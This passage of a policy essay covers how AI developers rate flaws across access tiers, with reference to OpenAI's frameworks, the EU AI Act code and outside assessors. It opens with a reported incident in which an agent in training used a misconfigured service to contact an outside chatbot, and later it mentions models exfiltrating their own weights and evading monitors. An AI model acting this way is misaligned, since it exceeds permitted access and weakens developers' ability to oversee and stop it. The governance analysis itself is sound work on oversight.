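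On 20 September an agent in training used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would shorten only the last part of the delay, because someone still has to decide to give the order.

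Three stages are too few to distinguish between access tiers. A model that goes from 25 vetted users to the whole public remains in external deployment. The Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment when a significant change in the conditions of release means the old one no longer applies. Its examples are letting customers train the model further, publishing the weights and adding major features. Opening a restricted tier to many more people might qualify, but the framework does not list it.

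Reviews could also begin before a model reaches its first tier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour), developers should have to produce structured documentation of why that run is safe enough to go on.

Other published frameworks also start from capability. METR's framework (2025) defines risk tiers by what a model can do and sets points during development and deployment when testers must reassess it. Tse and colleagues come closer to a widest-release rating because their framework is for models whose weights anyone can download.

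OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is sensible if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, but it also means that another developer's careless release can lower the standard for an OpenAI model that has not changed.

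### Internal use under European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can meet those duties by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

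Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a developer defines risk tiers mainly by capability and may also consider dispositions. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, so the code also covers models kept inside the company. Restricting a model to vetted users counts as a way to reduce the risk.

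The timing is less strict for internal models. The developer has to do the full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. Until then, it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when more people get access. A prototype that never goes on the market might never reach the deadline for a full assessment.

Whether such a prototype is "on the market" is partly a legal question. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. A powerful model that staff use every day could therefore fall under the Act even if it has no outside customers. It is less clear how this would apply to a prototype that runs only in tests.

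The code's reporting rules are close to a split rating. A developer must describe every version of a model that it sells or uses, including how their safeguards and risks differ. A developer that offered the same model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore have to describe both. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, so a regulator can see how much of the claimed safety depends on the tier.

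The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. These duties apply throughout the model's life. The code has no exception for structured tests, whereas the proposed AI Kill Switch Act in the United States would include one.

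OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its definition of risk includes harm from developing and storing a model, but its procedures apply mainly to released models. They apply to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That wording would cover an agent that evades its monitors, but it does not seem to cover an employee who uses an internal model for an attack.

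The two OpenAI frameworks also define serious harm differently. The legal framework's definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a flaw in an internal model could cause $10 billion of damage, that harm would be large enough for the legal framework, which covers internal models only in some cases. It would be too small for the Preparedness Framework, which covers Critical models throughout development.

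### The incentive to call a model internal

If internal models get lower ratings, developers have a reason to call their models internal, even though the label doesn't change what a model can do. A company could let thousands of employees and contractors use a model for months without releasing it, or give a favoured customer early access and call it a test.

Lower ratings would also save money. According to eWeek, OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. A team that avoided monitoring would save about a sixth of its total computing bill and avoid interruptions from false alarms.

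Company law can have the opposite effect. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's corporate structure, notes that the company's directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests when making safety and security decisions. A board committee can also supposedly halt releases. These arrangements help with decisions that reach the board, but a flaw that a product team has rated as minor may never reach it.

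A split rating removes part of the incentive to call a model internal, because the label doesn't affect severity. The label could still lead to a later deadline. To prevent that, the developer could base urgency on facts that an outsider can check, such as how many accounts and agents are active, which networks they can reach and who holds copies of the weights.

Someone other than the developer then has to check. In November OpenAI started a pilot with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with this access could find out whether a supposedly isolated prototype really is. To counter the incentive, they would also need the power to change a rating,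 or at least to publish their disagreement with it.

The EU code gives outside evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the developer can show that the model is similar to one already found safe. This is useful for restricted tiers, where the public cannot look for flaws. But the access covers only versions that correspond to a model on the market, so evaluators could not use it to inspect an unreleased prototype.

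Developers also need to update a flaw's rating when access to the model changes, preferably beforehand. Under the EU code, a developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. A rating rule could likewise require a new assessment before a developer adds new groups of users or new tools, widens network access or removes a safeguard. The rule would need to apply only to changes above a minimum size, because reassessing every flaw for each new customer would leave a safety team little time for repairs.

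Some changes, such as a rival's release or a leaked password, happen without a decision by the developer. Regular reviews can catch these. The EU code generally requires an updated report on a developer's most capable models every six months, but that interval is too long for a capability that open-weight models may match in four or five months.

A developer could instead give every extended deadline an expiry date. If nobody had confirmed by then that the model was still in the same tier, the flaw would get the deadline that applies to a public model. Forgetting to review a rating would then make the repair more urgent, whereas under a current-tier rule it leaves the flaw as a low priority.
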